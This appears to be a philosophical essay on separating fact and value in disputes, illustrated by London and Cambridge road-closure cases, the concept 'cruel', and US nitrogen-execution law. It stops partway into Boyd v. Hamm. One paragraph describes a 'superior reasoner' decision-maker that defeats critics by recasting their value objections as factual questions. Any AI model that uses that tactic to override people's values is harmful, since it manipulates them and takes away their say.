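# The entanglement of fact and value in contested decisions

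## What it means to challenge a decision on its facts or on its values

The fact/value distinction separates claims about how things are from claims about what is good, right or worth pursuing. In a factual challenge, people object that a public decision rests on a false or badly supported claim about how things are or what will happen. In a value challenge, they object that the decision pursues the wrong ends or gives them the wrong weight. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about how fundamental this distinction is, but officials and judges rely on it, or on something close to it, whenever they decide who should hear a complaint and what would count as an answer.

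A council that closes a road will hear challenges on both facts and values. Between January 2020 and March 2022, the London borough of Tower Hamlets introduced 14 road closures in part of Bethnal Green to create a "low traffic neighbourhood", which keeps through traffic off residential streets. Voters then elected a mayor who had promised to undo the scheme, and in September 2023 the mayor decided to remove all but one of the closures. In *Hawes v LBTH*, the Court of Appeal's judgment on that decision, Lord Justice Singh (2026) quotes the mayor's reasons at length, and they are a fair sample of the objections to road closures.

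Some of the reasons are factual. The mayor accepted that road closures make the air nearby cleaner, but said that they push traffic onto the surrounding main roads and that refuse lorries struggle to reach homes on time. Anyone who doubts these claims can count cars and check collection records.

The mayor added that the people who live on those main roads are typically less affluent and more often from ethnic minorities. This is another factual claim, and it counts against the scheme only for someone who thinks it is wrong to make the air cleaner on one street by making it dirtier on a poorer one. That person is challenging the decision on its values, and could do so even while accepting all of the council's traffic counts.

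Other objections combine fact and value. The mayor's main complaint was that the closures were divisive. A survey could measure how far residents disagree, but calling a scheme divisive also blames it for the disagreement, and few people use the word for a measure they think plainly right. Defenders of closures also make claims that combine the two. The BBC's *'Bitter' court case against bus gate dismissed* reports that Cambridgeshire County Council promised a "more enjoyable, safe place to visit" when it shut Mill Road bridge in Cambridge to private cars. Injury figures can help people assess whether a street is safe, but people must still judge how few injuries count as safe. In Bethnal Green, 58% and 59% of respondents in the two affected wards wanted to keep the closures, and the mayor cited the remaining 42% or so as evidence of division. That percentage is a fact, but whether it is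 a reason to scrap something that most respondents wanted depends on how much weight majorities and minorities should have.

Other objections concern procedure or legality and dispute neither the facts nor the aims of a scheme. Local Government Lawyer's *High Court finds council consultation on low traffic neighbourhood scheme was flawed* reports that a West Dulwich campaign group won against Lambeth Council because its consultation was unfair. The Bethnal Green residents won their appeal because a statute obliged the borough to carry out its approved transport plan.

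### From "is" to "ought"

The classic reason for keeping the two kinds of challenge apart comes from the Scottish philosopher David Hume, in Book III, Part I of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. Hume complained that every moral system he had read begins with statements joined by "is" and "is not", then switches without notice to "ought" and "ought not". Because "ought" expresses a new relation, he argued, the writer should explain how it could follow from statements that do not contain it.

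In the argument "closing this road will prevent two injuries a year, so the council ought to close it", the conclusion follows only with a second premise, roughly that the council ought to prevent two injuries a year even if that means closing the road. People leave that premise out because everyone involved accepts it, or because they hope everyone does. Those who challenge a decision on its values are very often refusing to accept this premise.

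Hume also argued that reason affects conduct in two ways. We use it to learn that something we would want exists, or to find the means of getting it. In his example, a person sees a fruit from a distance, wrongly supposes that it will taste good, and then picks the wrong way of reaching it. Hume insisted that these are the only two kinds of error. A critic of the road closure can likewise object that there is no benefit to gain because the street was already quiet, or that the closure will not produce the benefit. If both objections fail, Hume's account leaves no other way to challenge the decision on its facts.

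The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* explains that any non-trivial valid argument for an evaluative conclusion must have evaluative content somewhere in its premises, and that this can hold even if values are a special kind of fact. Hume traced vice to a feeling in the observer, but the logical point does not depend on that view. Someone who believes that there are true answers about fairness can accept it too.

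In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy and Other Essays*, the American philosopher Hilary Putnam (2002) separated an ordinary distinction between facts and values from a much stronger claim, the fact/value dichotomy. An ordinary distinction need not apply to every case, and it implies nothing about the structure of reality. We can, for example, tell judgments of chemistry from other judgments without drawing any such conclusion. The dichotomy is the claim that every statement is either wholly factual or wholly about values, and that only factual statements can be rationally settled. To illustrate the second part, Putnam quotes the economist Lionel Robbins, who wrote that "there is no room for argument" where values are in question.

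Putnam compares the distinction between fact and value to the one between truths of definition ("all bachelors are unmarried") and truths about the world ("robins have feathers"). Those examples are clear. Problems arose when the logical positivists, a twentieth-century school that took science as the model of all knowledge, insisted that all of mathematics and every sentence of physics must belong to one category or the other. Putnam advises keeping both distinctions without requiring either to cover everything.

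He also points out that nothing in the grammar of "it would be good to close the road and bad to leave it open" marks it as an "ought" statement. We classify it that way because we understand the words, so our sorting can be no more reliable than our grasp of words like "safe" and "divisive". The difficulty of sorting such words is evidence against the dichotomy, but it doesn't undermine the distinction, which still works perfectly well for the refuse lorries.

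### Disagreement in belief and disagreement in attitude

While Hume's point concerns arguments, the American philosopher Charles Stevenson (1963), in *Facts and Values*, distinguished two ways in which people disagree. Two people disagree in belief when they hold beliefs that cannot both be true and neither is content to leave the other's unchallenged. They disagree in attitude when one favours something that the other disfavours or favours less, so that both attitudes cannot be satisfied, and neither is content to leave the other's attitude as it is.

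People can disagree in belief even when they are arguing about attitudes. They do so when they argue over whether most voters will support a tax, or over how many Bethnal Green residents want the closures gone. In the second case, both people arguing might want the closures gone themselves.

People can disagree about facts without disagreeing about values, and vice versa. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* gives the case of two medical researchers who both want to cure a disease but disagree about whether a treatment will work. If they instead agreed on which treatments would cure which diseases, but had enough money for only one, they might still disagree about which disease to tackle.

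Stevenson thought that most real disputes involve disagreement in both belief and attitude. In his example, a union wants higher pay and the company does not, which is a disagreement in attitude. They probably also disagree about the cost of living and what the company can afford. He thought the attitudes predominate, for two reasons. First, they determine which beliefs are relevant. If the company points out that wages were far lower fifty years ago, the union will reply that this is true but irrelevant, because it changes nobody's attitude. Second, they determine when the argument ends. If the company agrees to higher pay, the union will stop arguing about the cost of living even though the two sides still disagree about it. But if they agree on every fact and still want different things, neither side will consider the dispute settled.

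This yields a test, although Stevenson did not lay it out as a procedure. If the parties would still disagree after agreeing on all the facts, some of their dispute is about values. In one of his own examples, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, a mother does not want her son to play football because it is dangerous. The son agrees about the dangers but wants to play anyway, so their dispute is at least partly about values.

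People never agree on all the facts, so in practice they can only settle a few and see whether the disagreement shrinks. Attitudes also shift with beliefs, so the parties may not know how they would feel if they were better informed. Stevenson thought it logically possible that two people who shared all their beliefs and made no errors of reasoning would stay opposed because of temperament, upbringing or social position, but he declined to say how often this happens. He called the opposite assumption, that agreement on the facts will always bring agreement on what to do, a useful working maxim without "any proper foundation of probability".

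Philosophers disagree about what the remainder is. Stevenson thought that once reasoning about beliefs runs out, only non-rational methods such as oratory are left. Putnam wanted to give up the idea of a rationally irresolvable ethical dispute, because further discussion is always possible. Ángel Manuel Faerna (2008), in *Moral Disagreement and the "Fact/Value Entanglement"*, doubts that this gets Putnam much further when the parties share no standards to argue from. Faerna also defends Stevenson's separation of beliefs from attitudes as a practical way to find out what a particular quarrel is about and what might reduce it. The test can serve that purpose whether Stevenson or Putnam is right.

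### The probability-and-weight model

A standard way of setting out a decision gives each kind of challenge its own place. List the options and the outcomes that each might bring. Give each outcome a probability, and a weight for how much it counts for or against. For each option, multiply the probability of each outcome by its weight and add the results:

score = (p₁ × w₁) + (p₂ × w₂) + …

The option with the highest score wins. Factual challenges go to the probabilities and value challenges to the weights.

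Suppose closing a road has a 0.6 chance of making a side street safer, which the council weights at +10, and a 0.5 chance of sending more traffic down the main road, which it weights at −8. Leaving the road open changes nothing and scores 0.

| | Safer side street | More main-road traffic | Score for closing | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council's estimate | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.5 × −8 = −4 | 2 | Close |
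| Different probability | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.8 × −8 = −6.4 | −0.4 | Leave open |
| Different weight | 0.6 × 10 = 6 | 0.5 × −14 = −7 | −1 | Leave open |

An engineer who puts the chance of extra traffic at 0.8 reverses the choice without questioning anyone's priorities. A main-road resident who accepts the council's forecast but thinks the harm deserves a weight of −14 also reverses the choice. When the disagreement is expressed in probabilities and weights, we can easily run Stevenson's test by giving both sides the same probabilities and seeing whether they still choose differently.

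However, readers cannot tell from the final score which number determined the result. In Bethnal Green, council officers scored three options. A compromise with one street closed and new camera filters scored highest overall, while full removal scored best on access for emergency services and disabled people, and keeping the scheme scored best on road safety and air quality. Ranking such options overall requires a judgment about how much air quality offsets how much ambulance access. The mayor chose removal but kept one closure. A critic who saw only the totals could not tell whether the mayor disagreed with the officers' forecasts or their priorities.

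The model works only if people can estimate the probabilities without relying on the weights, and they may not be able to for several reasons. The words that describe an outcome may already evaluate it, as "cruel" seems to (philosophers call such concepts thick). Someone must also decide how much evidence is enough to treat a harm as real, and the answer may depend on how bad a mistake would be, a problem called inductive risk. And a claim about what people would want if they were informed looks like a prediction, but it can be used to set the weights.

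### Who gets to decide, and who gains

Sorting facts from values matters in practice because different people decide different questions. The usual view is that experts should answer factual questions and that voters, or the people they elect, should set priorities. English planning law has its own division of labour. In *Tesco Stores Ltd v Secretary of State for the Environment and Others*, Lord Hoffmann (1995) said that no principle of planning law is more firmly settled than that planning judgment belongs to the planning authority or the minister. According to Estates Gazette's summary of the ruling, courts decide which considerations are relevant, and the decision-maker decides how much weight to give each one. Singh likewise declined to assess the merits of low traffic neighbourhoods.

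The legal distinction between lawfulness and merits does not quite match the philosophical one between fact and value, so a court can treat a factual objection as a challenge to the merits. Emma Rose, who challenged the Mill Road closure for a local campaign, argued that the council's reasons rested on a view of the facts that nobody could reasonably hold. In ordinary terms, that is a factual challenge. Mrs Justice Lang found enough evidence for the council's view, noted that the decision had required predictions from conflicting information, and dismissed the ground as a "thinly-disguised challenge to the merits", according to Local Government Lawyer's *Judge rejects legal challenge to traffic regulation order prohibiting private vehicle access*. A traffic forecast is a factual claim, but the judge left it to the committee as long as its view was reasonable.

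The parties have reasons to fight over whether a dispute is about facts or values, because the classification affects who wins. A council has engineers, traffic counters and consultants, while a residents' group mostly has volunteers, so the council has a large advantage when the question is what the traffic will do. Its engineers have no special standing on whether main-road residents should have to put up with that traffic. The party better equipped to argue about facts therefore gains whenever people agree to treat the dispute as factual.

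Recasting means restating a value challenge as a factual question and then treating the answer as if it settled the challenge. For example, a resident of a main road says that it is unfair to move traffic to her street, and the council replies with figures showing that the average resident of the borough now breathes cleaner air. The figures may be accurate, but they don't answer her complaint, which was about fairness to her street and not about the average. Not every factual reply to a value challenge is recasting. If she objects only because she believes that traffic on her street has risen, a traffic count showing that it hasn't is a proper answer, and she may well drop the objection.

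In a subtler version, the question is whether most people would approve of the closure if they understood its consequences. Stevenson considered a similar definition of "good" and rejected it because it makes what is good depend on how many people approve. A person can doubt that even a well-informed majority's approval makes a thing good, but the definition assumes that it does.

Recasting a value challenge as a factual one has limits when the two sides are roughly matched, since the objector can notice the substitution and say so. It is harder to counter a superior reasoner, a decision-maker that knows more and argues better than anyone who challenges it. Its opponents can expect to lose nearly every argument about what is true or what will happen. If it can also recast their value challenges as factual ones, and they cannot show where it did so, they will lose those too, whether or not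 they have any reason to share its ends.

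## Whether the word "cruel" can be split into a description and an evaluation

Suppose a council closes one of its care homes to save money. An 88-year-old woman goes to a home on the other side of the borough, and the friend who has shared her room for nine years goes somewhere else. Staff tell them on the morning of the move. The woman's daughter writes to the council: "That was cruel."

It is hard to say whether she has made a factual challenge or a value challenge. When she calls the move "cruel", she is describing it, because the word would be wrong if the two women had asked to live apart, but she is also condemning it. If somebody could separate the description from the condemnation, which philosophers call disentangling, officers could check the description against their records and everyone could then argue about the condemnation. If nobody can, her complaint has no obvious place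 in the probability-and-weight model.

Words like "cruel" are usually called thick concepts, a name the British philosopher Bernard Williams gave them in 1985. Thick concepts, which also include "brave" and "selfish", seem both to describe and to evaluate, whereas thin concepts, such as "good", "wrong" and "ought", evaluate with little or no description. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Williams thought that thick concepts are world-guided, because whether they apply depends on how things are, and action-guiding, because when one applies it often gives somebody a reason to act. He thought that thin concepts are only action-guiding. Anyone who believes in objective moral truths will reject that last claim, because they think that what is wrong also depends on how things are.

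It is safer to contrast words by how much they describe. If the daughter had written "that was wrong", the council couldn't tell whether she meant the short notice, the cost or the new furniture. Because she wrote "cruel", it knows to look for someone who suffered or lost something because of someone else. The contrast may also be a matter of degree. Samuel Scheffler pointed out that words such as "fair" and "just" describe less than "cruel" and more than "good". The main-road resident who calls a road closure "unfair" is using one of these intermediate words.

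### Foot's argument about "rude"

Philippa Foot (1958), in *Moral Arguments*, set out to show that people can't decide for themselves which facts count in a moral argument, any more than they can decide what counts as evidence of a brain tumour. Foot, a British philosopher, worked through a mild example:

1. "Rude" is an evaluative word. People use it to express disapproval and to discourage the behaviour.
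2. The word is correct only for behaviour that causes offence by showing a lack of respect.
3. Someone who agrees that a guest caused offence in this way can't deny that the guest was rude. If he tries, we will ask him what would be rude, and an answer such as "walking slowly up to a front door" shows that he has lost hold of the concept.
4. When nobody can consistently accept one statement and deny another, the statement they accept entails the one they can't deny.
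5. So a factual statement about offence entails an evaluative statement about rudeness, and the supposed barrier between "is" and "ought" has a hole in it.

The same steps seem to work for "cruel" if we begin with "he hurt her just for fun".

R. M. Hare, an English philosopher who held that moral words are used to prescribe conduct, made two replies. One was a classroom story, which Putnam retells. A boy punches a classmate for spitting in his face. The teacher calls the punch rude, and the boy later grants, with a grin, that it was. Hare took the grin to show that a person can accept the word without condemning the act. Putnam answers that the boy may well think rudeness counts against an act, but that the spitting outweighed it. A council that said "yes, it was cruel, but we had no choice" would likewise be conceding that the cruelty counted against its decision.

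According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts*, Hare also pointed out in 1963 that Foot's reasoning would take us from "he is German" to an ethnic slur for Germans, and from there to contempt for them. The same reasoning works with words that embody values many people reject, such as "lewd". One could argue that a dance is an overt sexual display, so it is lewd, so it is bad in a certain way. If each step follows, anyone who agrees that the dance is an overt sexual display must think it bad. Yet plenty of people agree that it is one and, without contradicting themselves, see nothing wrong with it. Foot's argument has the same form, so it can't force anyone to condemn something either.

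The parallel shows that people can agree on a description without having to share the attitude that usually goes with the word, but it doesn't show that the dance isn't lewd. People who dislike the word will avoid it, but refusing to say something doesn't make it false. Both encyclopedias compare this with refusing to call a dried plum a prune and cite Foot for the comparison, but Foot wrote that the two refusals are not alike. A person who won't call anything rude may be rejecting the whole practice of praising and blaming people for their manners, and arguments with such a person "would not so much break down as never begin".

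Foot's argument therefore doesn't refute Hume, and a sceptic could also question whether "lack of respect" is a value-free description. But the narrower result is useful in a dispute. Anyone who accepts the question "was it rude?" has to accept the usual evidence of rudeness. A council that replies "no, the move was not cruel" has accepted the daughter's question, so it can't reject evidence of cruelty just because it is inconvenient. It could avoid that evidence only by refusing to discuss cruelty at all, which few councils would want to do in public.

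### McDowell's outsider

Foot needed only a description that is enough to make an act rude. A complete split needs a description that fits every cruel act and nothing else. In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell argued that for some moral words no such description exists. McDowell wrote about an unnamed virtue in a close-knit community, but the argument carries over to "cruel":

1. If "cruel" splits into a value-free description and a separate condemnation, the description fits exactly those acts that competent speakers call cruel.
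2. In that case an outsider who grasped the description could predict which new acts those speakers would call cruel, without even trying to understand why they condemn them.
3. No outsider could do this.
4. So "cruel" doesn't split in this way.

Imagine a visitor who spends a month in a care home noting what the staff call cruel. They use the word for slapping a resident, hiding a letter from her, and laughing at a man who has wet himself, but not for giving a painful injection. The visitor must then predict whether they will call it cruel to tell a widow with dementia, for the tenth time, that her husband is dead. She could record every physical detail of what happens in the home and still be unable to predict this, unless she begins to see what the staff are objecting to.

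Williams thought that an observer could learn a word like "cruel" by grasping its evaluative point in imagination, without objecting to cruelty herself. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, complains that if this is supposed to be more than learning a value-free equivalent, it isn't clear how it differs from accepting the evaluation.

Putnam supports McDowell with cases that count against Hare's suggestion that the descriptive part of "cruel" is something like causing deep suffering. Surgeons who operated before anaesthetics caused terrible pain but were not normally being cruel. Someone who deliberately leads a talented young person into debauchery, to stop her from fulfilling her talent, may be extremely cruel even if the young person never feels any obvious pain. Putnam adds that "deep suffering" isn't value-free, since suffering is not just pain and "deep" does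 not just mean "a lot of". In his view, nobody can say what "cruel" describes without using the word or a synonym.

Failed definitions are evidence that "cruel" can't be split, but they aren't proof. People used the word "water" competently long before anyone knew that water is H₂O, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a value-free description might likewise match a moral word without being part of its meaning. To rule this out, McDowell's supporters need the stronger claim, called shapelessness, that cruel acts have nothing in common at any level of description except what we can see from an evaluative point of view. Shapelessness would explain why the outsider fails, but the main evidence that she does fail is our intuition about a thought experiment.

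Hare didn't share the intuition. He wrote that a hard-bitten person who cares nothing for kindness can still predict whom other people will call kind, by noticing that a new case is like the old ones. Blomberg objects that McDowell required the outsider only to try to make sense of other people's admiration, not to share it. Blomberg also objects that Hare assumes the old cases resemble one another in some value-free respect, which is what McDowell doubts. Blomberg puts the burden of proof on Hare, because Hare needs every thick concept to split into a description and an evaluation, while McDowell needs only one that doesn't.

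Simon Blackburn, who like Hare thinks that moral judgments express attitudes, conceded more. He agreed that the outsider would fail with some words, such as "funny", because we have no reason to expect everything people laugh at to share some further feature. He thought our reactions needn't be arbitrary even so, since we are consistent enough if it worries us when we react differently to two cases and can't say how they differ. But he put "cruel" among the words that do have a recognisable description, because people couldn't use such words to guide one another's conduct unless they knew what kind of act to look out for.

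Blackburn also had a reason for wanting to separate a word's description from its evaluation. He said that men who call grown women "cute" are admiring them for seeming childlike and unthreatening. A critic wants to say that these qualities are no ground for admiration, but she can't do so if the description and the admiration are fused. Those who believe in fusion can answer that calling someone cute still implies a rough description of her, which is all the critic needs.

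### Leaving blanks in the description

Elstein and Hurka (2009), in *From Thick to Thin*, accept that the outsider would fail but still defend the split. They think McDowell refuted only its crudest version, in which a complete description determines which acts the word covers and the evaluation only adds approval or disapproval. Ethnic slurs work like that, but they argue that more interesting words have an incomplete description, which speakers need values to complete.

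One of their patterns specifies only the general type of feature that matters. To call a distribution just is to say, roughly:

*It is good, and it has certain features as a distribution that make any distribution with those features good.*

The definition doesn't name the features, so two people can share the concept of justice and disagree about where it applies. One may think that a just distribution is an equal one, and the other that it rewards merit. As McDowell said, an outsider can't predict what a community will call just until she knows which distributions its members think good. Even so, the definition contains only a thin concept, good, and a descriptive one, distribution.

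Their other pattern puts a further evaluation inside the description. Courage involves accepting harm for the sake of goods greater than that harm, so someone who risks death to keep a robber from taking a nickel is foolhardy rather than courageous. Elstein and Hurka use this pattern to answer Putnam. They make cruelty depend on motive, so that a cruel person either wants the harm or is indifferent to it, and the surgeons therefore do not count as cruel. They also replace "pain" with "evil", which covers the loss of a great good, so ruining someone's talent can count as cruel.

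The daughter's complaint then has several parts, and they call for different kinds of answer:

| What "that was cruel" implies | Question about the move | Kind of question |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened to someone | Did the women lose touch, and how did they take it? | Factual |
| What happened was an evil | Is losing a close friend at 88 a serious harm if her health holds up? | Value |
| Those responsible wanted it or were indifferent | Did officers know of the friendship, and did they consider it? | Factual |
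| This makes the act bad | How much does such indifference count against a decision? | Value |

Elstein and Hurka call their definitions sketches, and this one is still too broad. A burglar is indifferent to his victims' loss, but few people would call an ordinary burglary cruel. The definition may also be circular if people can't tell whether something is an evil of the relevant kind without first asking whether inflicting it was cruel. Elstein and Hurka answer a similar objection about courage by appealing to the order of explanation, and the answer fits cruelty too. The move was cruel partly because losing her friend was bad for the old woman, not the other way around.

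If this analysis works, they have split "cruel" into simpler concepts, but one of them, evil, is still evaluative. They haven't found a value-free description that matches the word, and don't claim to have. Their analysis therefore doesn't let an official establish by measurement alone whether an act was cruel.

### Evaluation as part of use

Pekka Väyrynen looks at how people talk, and holds that listeners infer the overall condemnation from a speaker's choice of the word "cruel" and that it isn't part of the word's meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews the linguistic evidence on both sides.

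Some evidence suggests that condemnation is part of what "cruel" means. Someone who says that mocking an insecure person for fun is cruel but not bad in any way seems to contradict herself, as she would if "bad" were part of the meaning of "cruel".

Other evidence points the other way. A question normally doesn't imply what the corresponding statement asserts. Someone who asks "did she fall?", for example, doesn't imply that she fell. But the evaluation in a thick word remains when the statement is questioned or denied. People who see nothing good in chastity are equally reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", to say that she isn't, or to ask whether she is. A councillor who asks whether the move was cruel still takes it for granted that cruelty is bad. Speakers can also sometimes cancel the evaluation. Someone who enjoyed a carnival can sensibly complain that it wasn't lewd and hope that it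 will be lewd next year, without condemning anything.

On Väyrynen's account, a speaker who calls an act "cruel" is mainly saying that it was an act of a certain kind. The condemnation is in the background, and listeners infer it because they know that people who use the word mostly disapprove of such acts. If he is right, we cannot use thick words such as "cruel" to derive values from facts.

"Cruel" is a hard case for Väyrynen, however. Hardly anybody approves of cruelty, so it is hard to find speakers who use the word neutrally, and the encyclopedia cites evidence from Pascale Willemsen and Kevin Reuter that people cancel the evaluation less easily in negative words than in positive ones. The tests may also be too broad. If people could come to find "good" and "wrong" objectionable, as some find "chaste", the same evidence would suggest that even those words don't evaluate as a matter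 of meaning. Väyrynen's claim also covers only the overall condemnation. The description could still contain an evaluation, like the "evil" in Elstein and Hurka's definition, so officials might still need values to work out which acts are cruel.

### Putnam's wider case against the dichotomy

Putnam used "cruel" as one example in his larger case against the fact/value dichotomy. Much of that case concerns what people have taken a fact to be.

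Hume thought of a fact as something we can have a sense impression of, so it isn't surprising that he could find no fact to match "vice". The logical positivists began with a similar idea. In 1928 Rudolf Carnap, one of their leading figures, held that people could translate every factual statement into statements about their own sense experience. Physics made this hard to maintain, since nobody has a sense impression of an electron. By 1938 Carnap was willing to accept words like "electron" as long as the theory containing them helped predict experience. But that meant testing whole theories against experience rather than each sentence by itself.

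The positivists had dismissed ethics because its sentences seemed to be neither statements of fact nor true by definition. The American philosopher W. V. Quine then argued that nobody can divide the statements of science neatly into facts and conventions. He pictured our inherited knowledge as a grey fabric, black with fact and white with convention. The economist Vivian Walsh added that it might also be red with values, for all the positivists could tell.

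Putnam illustrates how little room the logical positivists' scheme left for ordinary description by imagining Carnap questioning a historian who has called a Roman emperor cruel and insists that this is a description. "Cruel" is neither an observation word like "blue" or "hot", which have a simple test, nor a term like "charge", which physicists introduce to explain and predict events. Carnap would therefore have to dismiss the historian's sentence as nonsense, although readers understand it and other historians can dispute it.

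These arguments remove a reason to believe in the dichotomy but do not show that it is false. Its defenders can look for other reasons, and Putnam says that they increasingly rely on metaphysical ones. An essay review, *The Last Collapse?* (2022), criticizes Putnam for overlooking the positivists' motives and disregarding an enormous literature in the philosophy of science on descriptive and evaluative statements.

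Putnam also argues that science itself depends on values. When scientists choose between theories, they prefer ones that are simpler, more coherent and more plausible, and these are judgments about what people ought to believe. Scientists can't independently check these preferences by counting how often the simpler theory turned out to be true, because they would have to use the same standards to decide which theories were true. Putnam thinks this circular justification is good enough, and denies only that a value-free one is available.

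An obvious objection is that simplicity is not a moral value. A doctor may prefer the simplest explanation of why a care-home resident has lost weight, but that preference has no bearing on whether it was cruel to move her. Putnam accepts that the values guiding theory choice serve the aim of describing the world correctly, while justice and compassion serve other concerns. Dall’Agnol (2013), in *Disentangling Facts and Values*, agrees that science relies on values but denies that this ties all values to facts. The objection is sound, but if physics depends on value judgments, a claim isn't beyond the reach of reason merely because it is a value judgment. This leaves open whether reason can settle disputes about cruelty.

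Dall'Agnol also describes a hospital case as a counterexample to Putnam. A baby born after 23 weeks developed a fatal bowel disease, and the hospital withdrew nutrition. Her parents, Christians who hoped for a miracle, went to court, but she died the night before the hearing. The two sides agreed about the disease but could still disagree about whether it was cruel to let her die, so Dall'Agnol concludes that we must keep facts and values apart. The case supports an ordinary distinction between them, which Putnam also accepts, but it doesn't support the idea that "cruel" has a value-free core. If the word had one, we would expect people who agreed on so many facts to be able to agree on whether it applied.

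### Whether entanglement helps anyone to settle a dispute

Suppose Putnam is right that nobody can separate the description in "cruel" from the evaluation. Faerna asks what difference this makes to two people who disagree. In his example, one person calls Ariel Sharon, the former Israeli prime minister, a cruel statesman. The other concedes that Sharon's policy towards the Palestinians was harsh and painful but denies that it was cruel. They won't settle this by examining each military operation, because they will describe the operations in different thick words too.

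Stevenson would have Sharon's critic and defender settle what they can about their beliefs and leave the rest to persuasion, while Putnam would have them keep discussing it. But Putnam also holds that people can use "cruel" discerningly only if they can identify in imagination with the point of view behind it. On this account, if the defender finally agrees that the policy was cruel, he has switched to another point of view. Faerna finds that switch hard to distinguish from the change of attitude that Stevenson attributed to persuasion, and notes that the critic might just as well have switched to the defender's point of view.

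Putnam takes a partial answer from the novelist and philosopher Iris Murdoch, who stressed that people can always improve their understanding of a concept like cruelty. Some changes of view would then be improvements, as when a nurse comes to see that teasing she thought harmless was cruel. He would still need to explain how the two people in Faerna's example could tell an improvement from a mere change while they disagree about what cruelty is.

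Faerna prefers the answer of the American philosopher John Dewey, from whom Putnam borrowed the idea of entanglement. On Dewey's approach, the critic is saying that the policy was needlessly harsh, and the defender that it was harsh but necessary. They disagree about how well the means suit the ends, and evidence bears on that. Dewey also wouldn't let the defender treat his end as fixed. An end, once achieved, has consequences, so the two must assess it as a means to whatever follows, and they must also consider the other damage done along the way. Calling the policy cruel then means that it involves a particular kind of mismatch between means and ends, which is both a matter of fact and something to avoid.

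This would raise the questions of whether the saving at the care home depended on separating the two women and whether a week's notice would have cost anything. If the answer to both is no, even the officers who most wanted the saving have a reason to admit that the move was cruel.

Dewey's approach helps less when people expect the same consequences but weigh them differently. If keeping the friends together would have cost a few thousand pounds a year, knowing the figure doesn't settle whether it was too much. The parties could look at what else the council would do with the money, as Dewey would recommend, but they would have to weigh that too. It also seems possible to be cruel without any mismatch between means and ends. A torturer's methods may suit his purpose perfectly, and a critic can call him cruel without first seeing what that purpose leads to.

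Dewey's method also carries a practical danger, because whoever runs the inquiry has a large say in which consequences it examines. A council that ran its own inquiry could use the method to recast the daughter's challenge as a question about costs and health. Dewey's rule against ignoring consequences protects her only if she can add to the consequences being examined.

### When the answer to "cruel" is a measurement

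Suppose the council investigates and writes back. It reports that two weeks after the move, her mother's weight, sleep and blood pressure had returned to their usual levels, and her mother had told staff that she was in no pain.

On Hare's account, this may be a good answer to whether the word applies. If "cruel" describes deep suffering and there was none, the daughter should stop using it. But whatever the figures show, she can still say that the council was wrong to part two old friends without warning. Splitting the word can therefore help her as well as the side with the measurements.

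McDowell and Putnam would say that the council hasn't even shown that the word is wrong, because no set of readings matches "cruel" and the officers who chose to measure blood pressure were answering a question she hadn't asked. But this defence means she can't give the officers a test in advance that would show whether she is mistaken, and an official who doesn't see what she objects to may honestly not know what to do about it. She will probably do better with comparisons than with definitions, for instance by asking whether the officers would call it cruel to part a married couple in the same way.

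Elstein and Hurka give the daughter a more precise reply. The council measured one kind of harm and tacitly assumed that losing a friend did not count as harm. It also did not address indifference, which she can investigate by asking for the emails in which officers planned the moves. If the emails show that the officers knew about the friendship and tried hard to find two places together, she has lost part of the argument on the facts and ought to withdraw the word "cruel".

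If Väyrynen is right, the daughter has left her condemnation in the background, where the council can ignore it while arguing about symptoms. She should state outright that a council should not separate old friends to save money, so that the officers have to accept or reject that claim. Foot's point helps her here, because officers who have denied that the move was cruel can't then treat a nine-year friendship as irrelevant. Dewey would ask the officers for more figures, about the friend as well as the mother, and about what a week's notice would have cost. The daughter has good reason to want those figures, as long as she doesn't agree beforehand to let them settle the matter.

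## How American courts decide whether a nitrogen execution is cruel

The Eighth Amendment forbids "cruel and unusual punishments", so judges have to decide which punishments are cruel, whether or not the word can be described without a value judgment. Since 2024 they have had to decide whether execution by nitrogen hypoxia, which only Alabama and Louisiana have used, is cruel. Prison staff strap a mask to the prisoner's face and run pure nitrogen through it until lack of oxygen kills him. The legal argument is mostly about what he goes through before he loses consciousness.

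### How "cruel" became a test with evidence

The Supreme Court built its test over three cases. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), a lethal injection case, the leading opinion said that a method is unconstitutional if it creates an "objectively intolerable risk of harm", and that a prisoner can't win by pointing to a slightly safer method. In *Glossip v. Gross* (2015), the Court required the prisoner to name an alternative method. In *Bucklew v. Precythe* (2019), it explained that judges can tell whether a state has cruelly "superadded" pain to a death sentence only by comparing the state's method with another that it could use.

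The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, combined these rulings in *Lee v. Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections* (2026). A prisoner must prove that the method carries a substantial risk of severe pain "over and above death itself". He must also name a feasible alternative that the state could readily adopt and that would significantly reduce that risk. The alternative need not currently be legal in his state, but under *Bucklew* the state may refuse it for a "legitimate penological reason", roughly a good reason related to running prisons and carrying out sentences.

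Witnesses can help with part of each requirement:

| Requirement | What evidence can show | What judges must still evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial risk of severe pain | What prisoners feel, how often and for how long | Whether that is "severe", and more than an execution may cause |
| Feasible alternative | Whether the state has the staff and equipment | How much delay and trouble the state must accept |
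| Significant reduction in risk | What the alternative feels like and how often it goes wrong | How to compare different kinds of suffering, and how big a difference is "significant" |
| No legitimate reason to refuse | What the state's reason is and whether it is true | Whether the reason is good enough |

The phrase "over and above death itself" is the hardest to apply. It implies that some amount of suffering is inherent in any execution, and a judge must decide what that amount includes before she can compare the witnesses' figures with it.

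Making a prisoner propose another way for the state to kill him has a rationale, though it may seem perverse. Elstein and Hurka tied cruelty to wanting harm or being indifferent to it, and a prisoner can rarely prove what officials feel. But if officials know of a practical method that would hurt much less and refuse it for no good reason, their refusal is fair evidence of indifference.

### *Boyd v. Hamm*

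In October 2025 Anthony Boyd, a prisoner on Alabama's death row, asked for a firing squad instead of nitrogen. Emily Marks, a federal trial judge, heard evidence for two days and refused to stop the execution. The Supreme Court also turned him down, and Alabama executed him with nitrogen. Justice Sotomayor's dissent in *Boyd v. Hamm* (2025), which two colleagues joined, lists Marks's findings.

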